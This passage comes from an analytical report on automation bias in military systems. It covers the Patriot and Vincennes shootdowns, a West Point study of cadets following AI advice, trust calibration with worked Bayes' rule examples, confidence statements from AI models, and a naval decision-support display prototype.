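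In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles left Patriot crews too little time to work through each engagement, so they switched to automatic mode. The Army was very pleased with the results, although outside scientists disputed how well Patriot had performed. Hawley writes that the Army then reduced its crews' training and experience, and that he warned of trouble in an unpublished 1992 paper. Kahn and colleagues note in their 2024 brief that official guidance had made automatic engagement the default by 2002.

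The Army expected heavy missile attacks when it invaded Iraq in 2003, but they did not come. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. According to the review, there were nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days that Patriot might have had to counter, and 41,000 aircraft flights, nearly all of them friendly.

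On the night of 22 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports the British inquiry's finding that the Tornado's descent matched the computer's criteria, which were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The jet's IFF was not working, probably because of a power failure that its cockpit did not indicate. The battery lacked the codes for one of the IFF modes that coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a limited picture of other air traffic.

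They had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's IFF, got no reply and launched. US Central Command concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The launch was a commission error in that people approved a wrong classification. But the definition of automation bias assumes that they had better evidence to check, and this crew had very little. The computer had classified the track as hostile partly because it gave no IFF reply, so the crew's own query gave them no independent evidence. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. However, the Army had trained its crews to engage early and trust the system, so much of what looks like bias was operators following their instructions.

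After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. It could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that a ready launcher would fire at once. The interceptor flew towards the false track until its seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18, which it hit, killing the pilot.

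Brookings describes this differently, citing a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report in which an operator approved the system's recommendation to fire without examining the information himself. Hawley's version probably deserves more weight because it is more detailed and he worked on the Army's study of the shootdowns. The Brookings account points to automation bias, since the operator approved a bad recommendation. According to Hawley, however, nobody meant to approve a launch, and the safeguard failed because an officer was mistaken about what the machine would do next.

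An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had taught them. The same board had criticised training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley argues that such drills make operators brittle in the way algorithms are, able to cope with familiar situations but not odd ones. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "is a de facto fully automated system", whatever its formal rules require.

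Hawley writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon, because people are so bad at watching for rare events. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the study, had described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

### The Army, the Navy and the Vincennes

Aegis and Patriot offer similar degrees of automation, from manual identification up to firing without human action. In their 2024 brief, Kahn and colleagues use this similarity to argue that an organisation can build automation bias into its procedures. In their view, the Army relied more on the machine and the Navy more on human decisions. They point out that several qualified sailors help identify a contact on an Aegis ship, even when the system is in an autonomous mode, and that a 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF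 equipment might be faulty.

The Army half of this argument is strong, because the 2002 guidance, the British inquiry and Hawley's account all describe an organisation that taught crews to trust Patriot. The evidence for the Navy half is weaker. The manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so its caution may have been a response to the disaster. The passage quoted in the brief also ends with a fixed rule that sailors must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct IFF reply does not come. That rule would have classed the Tornado as an enemy. The two systems also had different main jobs. A ballistic missile gives a crew less time than most aircraft do, and this is a reason to automate whatever an organisation's attitude to machines.

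Aegis could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking when the Vincennes shot down Flight 655. The brief is therefore also wrong to say that Aegis identified the flight as a civilian aircraft and that the crew failed to recognise this. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) goes further and wrongly presents the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected a correct identification.

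According to the records, the crew accepted a stray IFF reply that a second query did not confirm, which comes close to a commission error. But they also made too little use of the correct altitude data from Aegis and deferred to colleagues who were wrong. Telling them to trust their equipment more, or less, would not have corrected all of these mistakes.

### Cadets and the public

The 2026 paper is more useful for its experiment, which measured how people with some military training respond to good and bad advice. In May 2025 the researchers invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to take a survey, and 236 completed it. The cadets saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge whether each was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips, and its tail. In most rounds they then received advice from what the survey called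 an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

For comparison, they used 702 people from an earlier survey who had done the same task, had attended university and were no older than 25. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had run that survey in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Their results, published in 2024, suggested that people who know nothing about a technology such as AI tend to reject it, people who know a little tend to be overconfident in it, and greater experience brings better judgement.

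In rounds where the AI's advice was wrong but all the features were visible, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. These estimates adjust for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, and their 95% confidence intervals (4 to 12% and 15 to 21%) do not overlap. The paper also gives lower figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, but those appear to divide the errors by all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a tested adviser as for an untested one (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

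Kahn and colleagues report almost equal rates of algorithm aversion, 44% for the cadets and 45% for the public, and infer that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. This result is doubtful because the advice was right in only about half the rounds, so a rate of 44% of all rounds would mean that cadets refused nearly nine in ten pieces of good advice. The count almost certainly includes people who had already chosen the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

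It is also unclear why the cadets were better at resisting wrong advice. They were more accurate in the practice rounds, scoring 77% against the public's 52%, which is barely better than guessing because each aircraft was either friendly or enemy. A person who is guessing has good reason to take advice, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The cadets also knew more about AI, but across the combined sample that knowledge did not predict who followed wrong advice. This counts against the paper's preferred explanation, that education about AI protected the cadets. The public also took the survey three years before the cadets did, when ChatGPT and similar tools were not yet in wide use.

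Defense One's headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes beyond the evidence, because the researchers compared two groups that already differed and did not train either one. Horowitz told the outlet that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

People also followed the human analyst almost as often as the algorithm. Among cadets, the switching rate was 6.1% with the analyst and 6.5% with the algorithm; among the public, the rates were 11.1% and 12.1%. The survey may therefore have measured a general willingness to take advice, with little that is specific to machines. The same willingness would explain much of what happened on the Vincennes, where most of the bad information came from colleagues.

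The cadets faced no danger, fatigue or competing tasks, and their mistakes had no consequences. Hay, writing for the Modern War Institute, says it is unknown how automation bias will appear in Army units under the stress of combat. The survey could not detect omission errors, because people who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

The design probably made wrong advice easier to resist than it would be in the field, because the cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice. The Patriot crew saw a missile symbol from the start and never had an opinion of their own to defend. Skitka's students, who also had no step for forming a judgement first, followed 65% of wrong instructions. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with the cadets' 8%, but the gap is large enough to suggest that it matters whether people form a judgement before they see the advice.

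The advice was also wrong about half the time, which no army would accept in a working system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently very accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. This is probably because people who rarely see an aid fail get little practice at catching its mistakes. A more accurate aid can still reduce total mistakes because it makes fewer itself, but the person checking it becomes less likely to catch the rest.

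## Matching trust to how reliable the machine is

Operators miss an aid's errors when they trust it too much and reject good advice when they trust it too little. The standard remedy for both is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the aid is in the case at hand. Operators with calibrated trust follow the aid in the kinds of cases where it is nearly always right and check it where it often fails. To do this, they have to know which kind of case they are facing, and the aid's average accuracy is a poor guide to that.

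### Trust and reliance

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), reviewed research on trust between people and applied it to machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve his goals when he is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does, such as following the advice. They link trust to reliance using a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often interfere. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or doubt it but follow it anyway because he is overloaded.

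The students in Skitka's study underestimated their aid's reliability, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. A commander who surveys his staff and finds that they are sceptical of an AI system therefore learns little about how they will use it. To find out, he would have to watch what they do when it is wrong.

Choosing sceptical people for the job may not help either. In an experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53% of an aid's failures, while low scorers detected 19%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine's performance, but they call for more research.

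### What a "missile" label is worth

The air traffic over Iraq in 2003 shows why average accuracy is not enough to judge how far to trust a classifier's labels. The first 30 days saw nine missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft flights. Suppose a classifier were right 99% of the time about both (an assumed figure, not a measurement of Patriot). It would label about 9 missiles correctly, but it would also label 1% of the aircraft, or 410 of them, as missiles. Only 9 of its 419 "missile" labels, or about 2%, would be correct.

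Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Let M mean that the object is a missile and L that the classifier has labelled it one:

P(M given L) = P(L given M) × P(M) / [P(L given M) × P(M) + P(L given not M) × P(not M)]

Here P(M) is 9/41,009, or about 0.00022, so the probability that a contact labeled "missile" is a missile is (0.99 × 0.00022) / (0.99 × 0.00022 + 0.01 × 0.99978), or about 0.021. The same calculation is easier in odds. The classifier gives the "missile" label to 99% of missiles and 1% of aircraft, so the label multiplies the odds of a missile by 99, from about 1 to 4,600 to about 1 to 46.

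The classifier's "aircraft" labels, by contrast, would be wrong about once in 450,000 times. An operator should therefore accept an "aircraft" label almost without question but doubt a "missile" label. The overall accuracy does not show this difference. A device that labelled everything "aircraft" would be right 99.98% of the time but would miss every missile.

If the heavy attack the Army expected had come, with 1,000 missiles among the same 41,000 flights, the classifier would have labeled 990 missiles correctly and mislabeled 410 aircraft as missiles, so 71% of its "missile" labels would have been true. In a raid with as many missiles as aircraft, 99% would be true. The classifier is equally accurate in all three cases, but its "missile" labels are more often true when missiles make up more of the traffic.

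The earlier rule was to fire only when the probability of an attack is greater than A/(A + B), where A is the loss from hitting a harmless aircraft and B is the loss from sparing an attacker. At 2%, firing on the label alone makes sense only if letting the missile through is more than 46 times as bad as shooting down a harmless aircraft. At 71%, it makes sense even if letting the missile through is only half as bad.

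If a second sensor of the same accuracy also indicated a missile, the 2% would rise to about 68%. This holds only if the second sensor's errors are independent of the first's, so repeating the IFF query that the computer had already used would not have the same effect.

The real Patriot did much better than the imaginary classifier, or else crews and procedures stopped most of the false labels. By Hawley's count, two of its 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. That is nearly one engagement in five, though only about one mistaken engagement per 20,000 flights, out of 41,000 flights in total. The comparison with flights is rough, since each battery saw only some of them and most aircraft look nothing like a missile, but it suggests that errors must be extremely rare when real targets are so few.

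### Knowing when the aid is likely to fail

Lee and See distinguish several ways trust can be poorly matched to a machine. Calibration, in their narrow sense, is the match between the level of trust and the machine's capability. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. An operator who trusted every label moderately might have the right level of trust on average but no resolution. They also want trust to be specific to the function or mode in use and to the moment, so that it falls when conditions make the machine less reliable.

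An organisation can write this specificity into its rules. According to Brookings, by about 2020 the Army's manual allowed Patriot crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, while crews typically engaged ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. This makes some sense because ballistic missiles leave less time, but the rule depends on the computer's own classification of the target. The computer had classified the British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so under this rule the aircraft would have been among the targets that crews typically engage automatically.

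To judge when a machine will fail, people need more than its track record. Lee and See list three kinds of information: performance (what the machine has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Patriot's record against Scuds in 1991 gave crews a reason to trust it. But its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, and its automatic logic came from a system for nuclear war at the edge of space. Both were reasons to doubt it among friendly jets. A crew that knew only its performance could not have foreseen the danger to those jets.

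Lee and See credit the idea of resolution to Marvin Cohen, Raja Parasuraman and Jared Freeman, whose 1998 paper, *Trust in Decision Aids*, set out a model of trust. Cohen and Freeman had also worked on critical-thinking training for naval officers, and the model applies the same habits to judging machines. It treats trust as an argument about when an aid will be right, with grounds for the conclusion and exceptions that would defeat it. A Patriot operator might reason that a track is probably a missile because the computer has classified similar tracks correctly before, unless friendly aircraft are descending nearby or their IFF has failed. Unlike a general feeling of confidence, the exceptions give the operator something to check.

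Checking takes time, so it is only sometimes worth doing. Let C be the expected loss from the delay, and assume that a check always gives the right answer. Checking is the best choice when C is smaller than both the expected loss from firing at once, (1 − p)A, and the expected loss from holding fire, pB. When p is close to 0 or 1, one of these two losses is already small, so a check gains little. As time runs out, C grows and fewer cases justify a check. An operator with good resolution can use his few checks on the doubtful labels, which he could not pick out if he trusted every label equally.

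### Telling users how reliable the aid is

Canada's defence research agency tested whether people rely on an aid more sensibly when they know how reliable it is. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises three experiments by Wang, Jamieson, Hollands and Neyedli on a simulated aid for infantry. The real device sends a laser query from a soldier's rifle, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the target may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is missing or broken. Soldiers therefore face the same problem with a missing reply that the crew of the Vincennes faced with IFF.

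Earlier measures of reliance were weak, so the researchers built one from signal detection theory. They used the proportion of enemies and the proportion of friends that a person shoots at to calculate sensitivity, which is how well the person tells enemies from friends, and response bias, which is how readily the person shoots.

The best response bias depends on how bad each mistake is and on the mix of targets. When a figure gives no reply, a soldier should shoot if what he sees is more than (A/B) × (share of friends/share of enemies) times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend, where the shares are of targets that give no reply. If half of those targets are enemies and the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1. If 80% are enemies, it falls to 0.25, so he should shoot even when the figure looks somewhat more like a friend. A soldier relies on the aid too little if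 his bias shifts less than this between the two conditions, and too much if it shifts more.

Wang and colleagues had 24 people do the task with and without the aid, and told half of them how reliable it was. Those who weren't told had difficulty estimating its reliability. Those who were told trusted the aid and relied on it more appropriately. Trust correlated with beliefs about reliability, and reliance correlated with trust, but beliefs and reliance were not strongly correlated. Bryant infers that beliefs affect reliance through trust, which fits Lee and See's chain. The evidence for this is weak, because two moderate correlations in a chain would produce only a weak correlation between beliefs and reliance, and with 24 people a weak correlation is hard to distinguish from none.

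In the second experiment, changing the form of the aid's feedback and how it was activated affected people's trust but generally not their reliance. A trust questionnaire would have detected a difference that hardly affected their shooting.

The third experiment compared ways to display the aid's reliability. People were better at telling friends from enemies when a graphic became dimmer and more degraded as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the reliability with the identification than when it showed them separately, probably because people can't easily take in one without the other when the two are combined.

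A soldier needs to know how reliable the aid is, but he also needs a sense of how common enemies are. Another experiment in the Canadian project suggests that a general warning is a crude way to give him that sense. When 28 reservists read that there was a general threat in the area, they did not get significantly better at detecting hostile targets, but they misidentified slightly more friends and neutrals as hostile.

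Live-fire tests of such aids are rarer. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes a 2003 test in which 12 American military police fired rifles fitted with an identification aid while wearing goggles that let through varying amounts of light. The aid was 100% reliable in some conditions and 60% in others. Combining poor vision with an unreliable aid is realistic, because a soldier who cannot see well needs the aid most and is least able to catch its mistakes.

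Telling people the true reliability seems to work better than trying to correct their trust through feedback. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), feedback designed to calibrate trust did not make people's use of an automated adviser more accurate, nor did it add to the benefit of showing them the basis of the advice. The Canadian researchers had set the aid's reliability themselves, so they could simply state it, but armies often lack that advantage. Jamieson told Motherboard, in *Can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot*, that people would not tell his group how reliable real devices were because the information is sensitive. If soldiers can't get the figure either, they have to estimate it from experience, which the people in the first experiment did badly.

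### Confidence statements from AI models

An AI model can give a confidence figure for each output, which in principle is what calibrated trust requires. A classifier computes a score for each label, and a language model can include a confidence estimate in its written answer. These figures are calibrated if about 80% of the outputs marked 80% are right, and likewise at other levels. They also need resolution, which means they must separate outputs that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely. If a model marked every output with its average accuracy, its figures would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide which outputs to check.

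Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. If developers tested the imaginary missile classifier on equal numbers of missiles and aircraft, a "missile" label with 99% confidence would be calibrated. Over Iraq in the spring of 2003, the same label with the same confidence would be correct about 2% of the time.

A further problem with language models is that their developers have often rewarded them for sounding sure. In the 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai of OpenAI and colleagues argued that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than one that admits uncertainty.

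People then infer how confident a model is from its wording. Also in 2025, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, compared language models' confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read those answers. Readers overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' ordinary explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. They judged accuracy better when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the probability the model had internally assigned to its answer. Those probabilities therefore held useful information about the models' errors that their normal prose did not convey. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the gap may be smaller in current ones. The study also used general knowledge and exam questions, and models have seen a great deal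 of similar material, unlike a new enemy's tactics.

Even a well-calibrated confidence figure may not reduce a person's errors. People who follow the aid less when its confidence is low will catch more of its mistakes but also reject more of its correct advice. They will make fewer errors overall only if they have other evidence to tell the two apart. De Visser, Cohen and colleagues (2014), in *A design methodology for trust cue calibration in cognitive agents*, proposed building displays around visual cues to a system's actual trustworthiness, so that operators who can't follow its algorithms can still judge when to trust it. The quality of these cues is limited by how well the developers know when the system fails.

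### When the tested reliability no longer applies

Developers measure reliability in tests, but a new enemy or theatre may differ from the test conditions in ways nobody foresaw. A displayed percentage could then do harm by looking precise when it is no longer accurate. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher quoted by Brookings, argues that the battlefield will always vary more than the data used to build and verify a system. Wood and Rebera (2026) add in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that users of an opaque system may not know which mistakes could occur, or why. In that case, they could not write down the exceptions that Cohen and colleagues' model requires.

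If the mix of traffic has changed but the machine's error rates haven't, a staff officer can correct for this fairly simply by putting a local estimate of the mix into Bayes' rule, as in the Iraq example. Even a rough estimate would be far better than none. This doesn't work if the error rates have changed, for instance because an enemy has learned to fly beneath airliners.

An army could also keep measuring a system's error rate in the field, but this takes a long time when errors are rare. If a system makes no errors in n independent cases, one can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/n. For half of the "missile" labels over Iraq to be true, the classifier could mislabel no more than about one aircraft in 4,600. To establish that, its operators would have to watch about 14,000 aircraft pass without a false label. A display could at least show how many cases its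 percentage is based on and whether they came from this theatre.

Holland Michel wants developers to separate the failures they can anticipate from those they cannot. A warning that present conditions fall outside the tested range would help with the first kind, and would be less misleading than a percentage. For the second kind, the operator has to be willing to doubt the machine without a warning. After 2003 the Army changed its Patriot training to acknowledge that the system can be wrong, and taught crews to question its classifications. Hawley counts this among the most important changes, though he adds that the Army did not substantially lengthen the training.

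Wood and Rebera put more weight on character and judgement. They think people with good practical judgement can use opaque systems responsibly if they know at least the basics of how the systems work. In their example, a system flags an unarmed man as a threat, and a person who reviews the video sees that he has no weapon. The example works because the reviewer can interpret the video himself. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, however, people can acquire intuition about the machine only through practice with prompt and accurate feedback, and in a new theatre they have not yet had that practice.

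Another reply is to make it less dangerous to wait when in doubt. Larry Lewis, who wrote the 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report that Brookings cites, suggests letting uncrewed systems take more of the risk, so that they can wait or move closer before anyone decides to fire. In the formula, this lowers B, the loss from wrongly holding fire, and so raises the probability needed to justify a shot. It would help when a drone is watching an unidentified vehicle, but not when a ballistic missile may be falling on a city.

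## A naval display built to support the commander's own judgement

An operator who doubts a machine's label needs other evidence to check it against but has little time to find any. In the mid-1990s the TADMUS researchers built a prototype display to show that evidence to the two people who decide whether a warship fires, the commanding officer and the tactical action officer.

### Supporting the decision without automating it

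According to Morrison and colleagues, the prototype was meant to "leave as much decision making with the decision makers as possible". The designers decided that it should not filter the data or process them heavily. It used data already in the ship's systems and changed how and when officers saw them, mostly by turning numbers into pictures.

This rule rested partly on laboratory research. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, distinguish command displays, which show the user what to do, from status displays, which show what is known about the situation. They cite work by the psychologists Andre and Wickens in which people performed better with status displays. Someone who receives a command has to reason backwards to the situation that would justify it. An officer who received a command to engage an aircraft would still want to go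 through the reasons before giving the order.

Rummel (1995), in *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, interviewed seven commanding officers and nine tactical action officers about draft screens. One draft listed the evidence for several explanations of a contact's behaviour, and officers could choose the full list or a shorter one that left out facts common to every explanation. Of those who chose, 82% preferred the full list, but too few chose for the preference to be statistically significant. The officers wanted to be able to check the machine's reasoning, though they did not expect to do so every time.

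### Modules built around observed errors

Each part of the display addressed a kind of error that officers had made in the earlier simulator experiments. Some had misremembered whether a contact was climbing or descending, so one module plotted the contact's altitude against its distance from the ship, showing its past and present positions. In the revised prototype, an arrow beside the altitude figure also showed whether the aircraft was rising, level or falling. Jaffe had asked for nearly the same thing in the 1970s, and Crowe in 1988. Hutchins and colleagues note that five people at separate displays on the Vincennes reported a descent, and they attribute the error to the displays not showing past altitudes.

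Other officers had focused on one contact and neglected the rest. To help them, the revised prototype showed a row of buttons along the bottom of the screen, one for each high-priority contact, with the most urgent on the left. The buttons changed places when the priorities changed, which the designers hoped would catch the eye of an officer absorbed in something else. The earlier version used a ranked list for the same purpose.

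The most common error had been leaving out a required action. A module called the response manager showed each planned action, such as a warning, as a bar covering the distances at which the action would be useful. A pointer marked the contact's current distance, and colours distinguished finished actions from those still to do.

Such reminders could push a crew towards firing. Several officers in Rummel's interviews objected to a draft that put a tick beside each condition in the rules of engagement once the contact met it, because they thought a column of ticks might lead to a premature shot. One pointed out that a captain may have good reason not to fire even when every condition is met. Hutchins and colleagues say they wanted to avoid a "checklist mentality", but the response manager still showed officers what to do next. They acknowledge that it combined a command display with a status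 display.

Officers disliked one module, which compared a contact with typical values for threats and non-threats and used coloured squares to show which of the contact's features fitted. It should have suited them, since they mostly judge contacts by feature matching, but they did not use it as the designers had intended, so the revised version left it out. A commanding officer had told Rummel that he had once tried a similar chart in training and found that "good guys could be shot" if people followed it blindly. Officers were much happier with the altitude profile, which let them do the matching themselves.

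### One contact in the evidence panel

The module that matters most for oversight was the "basis for assessment" panel, an evidence display that set out the data for and against an assessment and what was unknown or assumed. The designers meant it for confusing contacts, which officers have to judge by story generation. They also hoped it would counter the habit of keeping a first assessment regardless of later data. As support, Hutchins and colleagues cite a study of Army intelligence analysts in which displays that explicitly showed uncertainty about enemy positions reduced confirmation bias.

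Rummel's report contains a draft screen for a contact numbered 7013, which is descending, gaining speed and not answering warnings. The draft listed only supporting evidence and assumptions, because the researchers had expected contrary facts either to rule an explanation out or to appear as support for a rival one. The later panel added the other two lists. Sorted into all four, with the weapon example that Morrison and colleagues give, contact 7013 would look roughly like this:

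| | If it is a threat | If it is an aircraft in distress |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | Ignores warnings; off the commercial route; took off from a hostile site; probably a fighter | Constant course; moderate speed; no fire-control radar |
| Evidence against | No fire-control radar | Off the commercial route; probably a fighter |
| Unknown | Whether it carries a weapon | Whether it carries a weapon |
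| Assumptions | It carries a weapon; its fire-control radar is broken | Its IFF, radio and navigation equipment have failed |

An officer who calls this contact a threat has to assume that it carries a weapon, although no sensor has detected one. Once the display shows this assumption, he can try to test it. Morrison and colleagues suggest sending a friendly aircraft already nearby to look at the contact. This takes time, and Rogers, who had known of Flight 655 for less than four minutes, could have done it only if an aircraft had been very close.

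The other assumption is that the fighter's fire-control radar is broken. An officer who believes the fighter is attacking has to assume this, because an attacking fighter would be expected to use that radar and this one has not. The assumption is useful even if nobody can test it, because the panel records it as a conflicting fact the officer has explained away, and Cohen had warned that people under stress lose count of these.

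Counting assumptions is only a rough guide, however. One electrical fault could cause all three failures that the distress explanation needs, so that explanation may be less far-fetched than it looks. A power failure had probably disabled the IFF of the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. The lists also leave out how common each kind of contact is, which can matter more than any single item of evidence. And the panel had a fixed set of possible conclusions, so it could not show an explanation that nobody had foreseen, such as a mix-up between two contacts.

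"Probably a fighter" is also weaker evidence than the items beside it, because someone or something inferred it from other data, yet it appears in the same list as a measured course. The "F-14" tag on the Vincennes's large screen had the same defect. An evidence panel on that ship might have shown the airliner's climb as evidence against an attack, but it might also have shown the stray military IFF reply as evidence for one. To discount that reply, an officer would have had to know that it came from an aircraft parked at the airfield. The designers let users call up the raw data for any contact, but this helps with such a reply only if the data show where it came from.

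### The machine's own assessment

The prototype made some judgements for the officers. It classified each contact as a threat, a non-threat or unknown, and ranked contacts by priority. The evidence panel showed the data behind an assessment the computer had already made. Hutchins and colleagues expected the system to save time by doing much of the officers' mental processing, leaving them to concentrate on questions such as whether to engage. That division of work is hard to reconcile with a rule against heavy processing, because identifying a contact usually determines what to do about it.

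Officers also saw the computer's verdict before the evidence for it, which added to the problem. In the version Hutchins and colleagues describe, the verdict of threat or non-threat appeared in the top left corner, among the contact's course, speed and altitude, while the evidence panel was in the lower half of the screen. They imagined an officer checking the priority list for contacts he had missed, then opening the panel if he questioned a ranking. An officer who saw nothing odd in the ranking would have no reason to open it.

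Rummel's interviews suggest that some officers would have worked this way. Eleven officers described how they would use the whole display. Five would have started with the data on a contact. Three would have started with the computer's priorities and suggested responses and then looked for support. One of these three said that, for a fast aircraft, he would go straight from the alert to the response manager and treat the evidence as background. The remaining three were reluctant to use the display much at all, and one of them said that "people tend to rely too much on machines." The officers were looking at still pictures and imagining what they would do, so these numbers are weak evidence of how they would use the display in practice. But those who started with the computer's suggestions would have seen its conclusion before forming their own, which favours automation bias.

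The display also relied on assumptions outside the evidence panel, where they were harder to notice. The altitude profile showed the area from which a contact could launch its weapons, based on the worst case, even though the aircraft might be carrying none. One of the officers Rummel interviewed feared that such ranges would suggest hostile intent and lead to premature firing. Another doubted that a computer could usefully rank contacts whose weapons were unknown, because its automatic assumptions tended to be too pessimistic.

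After using the prototype, officers asked to be able to override its priorities and threat assessments. Morrison and colleagues attribute this to the way officers reason. Officers reach an intermediate conclusion about a contact, such as how urgent it is, and use it to answer the next question. If the machine's conclusion is wrong and they cannot change it, the rest of the display keeps reflecting a judgement they have rejected. Morrison and colleagues say the revised version incorporated the officers' suggestions, but their description of it includes no override.

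If an officer mistakenly uses an override to change a contact to "threat", the display could repeat his error to everyone else with the machine's apparent authority, as happened when a sailor typed "F-14" on the Vincennes. A display with an override would therefore need to show whether a person or the computer made each assessment. In later Navy research, *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher built a model of how Navy personnel assess air threats and proposed guidelines for displaying such assessments.

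### The eight-team trial

Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version of the prototype with eight teams of expert naval officers in a simulated combat information center. Each team worked through four peacekeeping scenarios, two with its usual displays alone and two with the prototype added, for a total of 32 runs. The scenarios involved little time and many contacts, a lot of them ambiguous. The researchers varied the order of scenarios and displays between teams so that practice would not favour either condition.

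At set points in each run, the researchers asked the officers which contacts were of greatest tactical interest and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. With the prototype, teams named significantly more of the critical contacts at the early and middle points (p below .05). There was no real difference at the late point, perhaps because the important contacts had become obvious by then. Teams using the prototype were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats.

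The prototype did not change how many contacts the teams warned or illuminated with radar, though the researchers had predicted that better-informed teams would delay such provocative steps. Several of their experts argued afterwards that warnings were a poor measure, since a captain who understood the situation might rightly hold back. They may be right, but officers can also use a warning to test an assessment, and there was no sign in the trial that the display led them to do so more often.

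Observers checked once a minute whether each officer was attending to the display, and he was in 66% of the samples. The teams also exchanged less sensor data by voice. This might have helped on the Vincennes, where the false reports of descent were spoken while the consoles showed the correct altitude. But conversation also lets a crew catch mistakes, as NASA's checklist experiments had suggested. Teams with the prototype, however, tended to ask more often which contact an unclear order referred to, though the difference was not statistically significant.

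Eight teams are a small sample, and the statistics may make the results look more certain than they are. Where the paper reports a test in full, the figures imply 16 paired observations, so each team was probably counted twice. Results from the same team are not independent, and treating them as if they were usually overstates the certainty.

The researchers lacked the resources to test the modules separately, so the evidence panel's separate contribution is unknown. Officers spent most of their time on the upper half of the screen, which held the contact summary, the altitude profile and the response manager. They still rated the evidence panel highly, particularly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, and said it helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. One of the commanding officers in Rummel's interviews had said he would have time to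 read the display only when he did not need it. Morrison and colleagues state that the panel reduces the likelihood of attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, but the trial recorded only the officers' opinions on this, not the effect itself.

The paper also doesn't report how many defensive actions officers took against harmless contacts, which is a serious gap because this research began with the shooting down of an airliner. A display that only made officers quicker to judge any contact a threat would also have increased timely action against real threats. The Canadian researchers later used signal detection measures, which could have revealed such a shift.

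The result on critical contacts has a similar weakness. The prototype had its own ranked list of contacts, so if that list agreed with the experts, a team could have scored as well by reading out the top of it as by understanding the situation. Morrison and colleagues take the result to mean that officers understood the situation better, and they may still be right.

Distinguishing the two would require a run in which the machine was wrong, and Morrison and colleagues report none. They do not say how often the prototype's assessments were correct, or whether any officer rejected one. The prototype also received its data directly from the program that ran the scenario, so it would have received a false reading only if the scenario's writers had included one. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that a well-designed display helps experts notice important contacts sooner when the machine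 is working properly, but it provides no evidence that the display helps them catch the machine's mistakes.

### Later tests of the prototype

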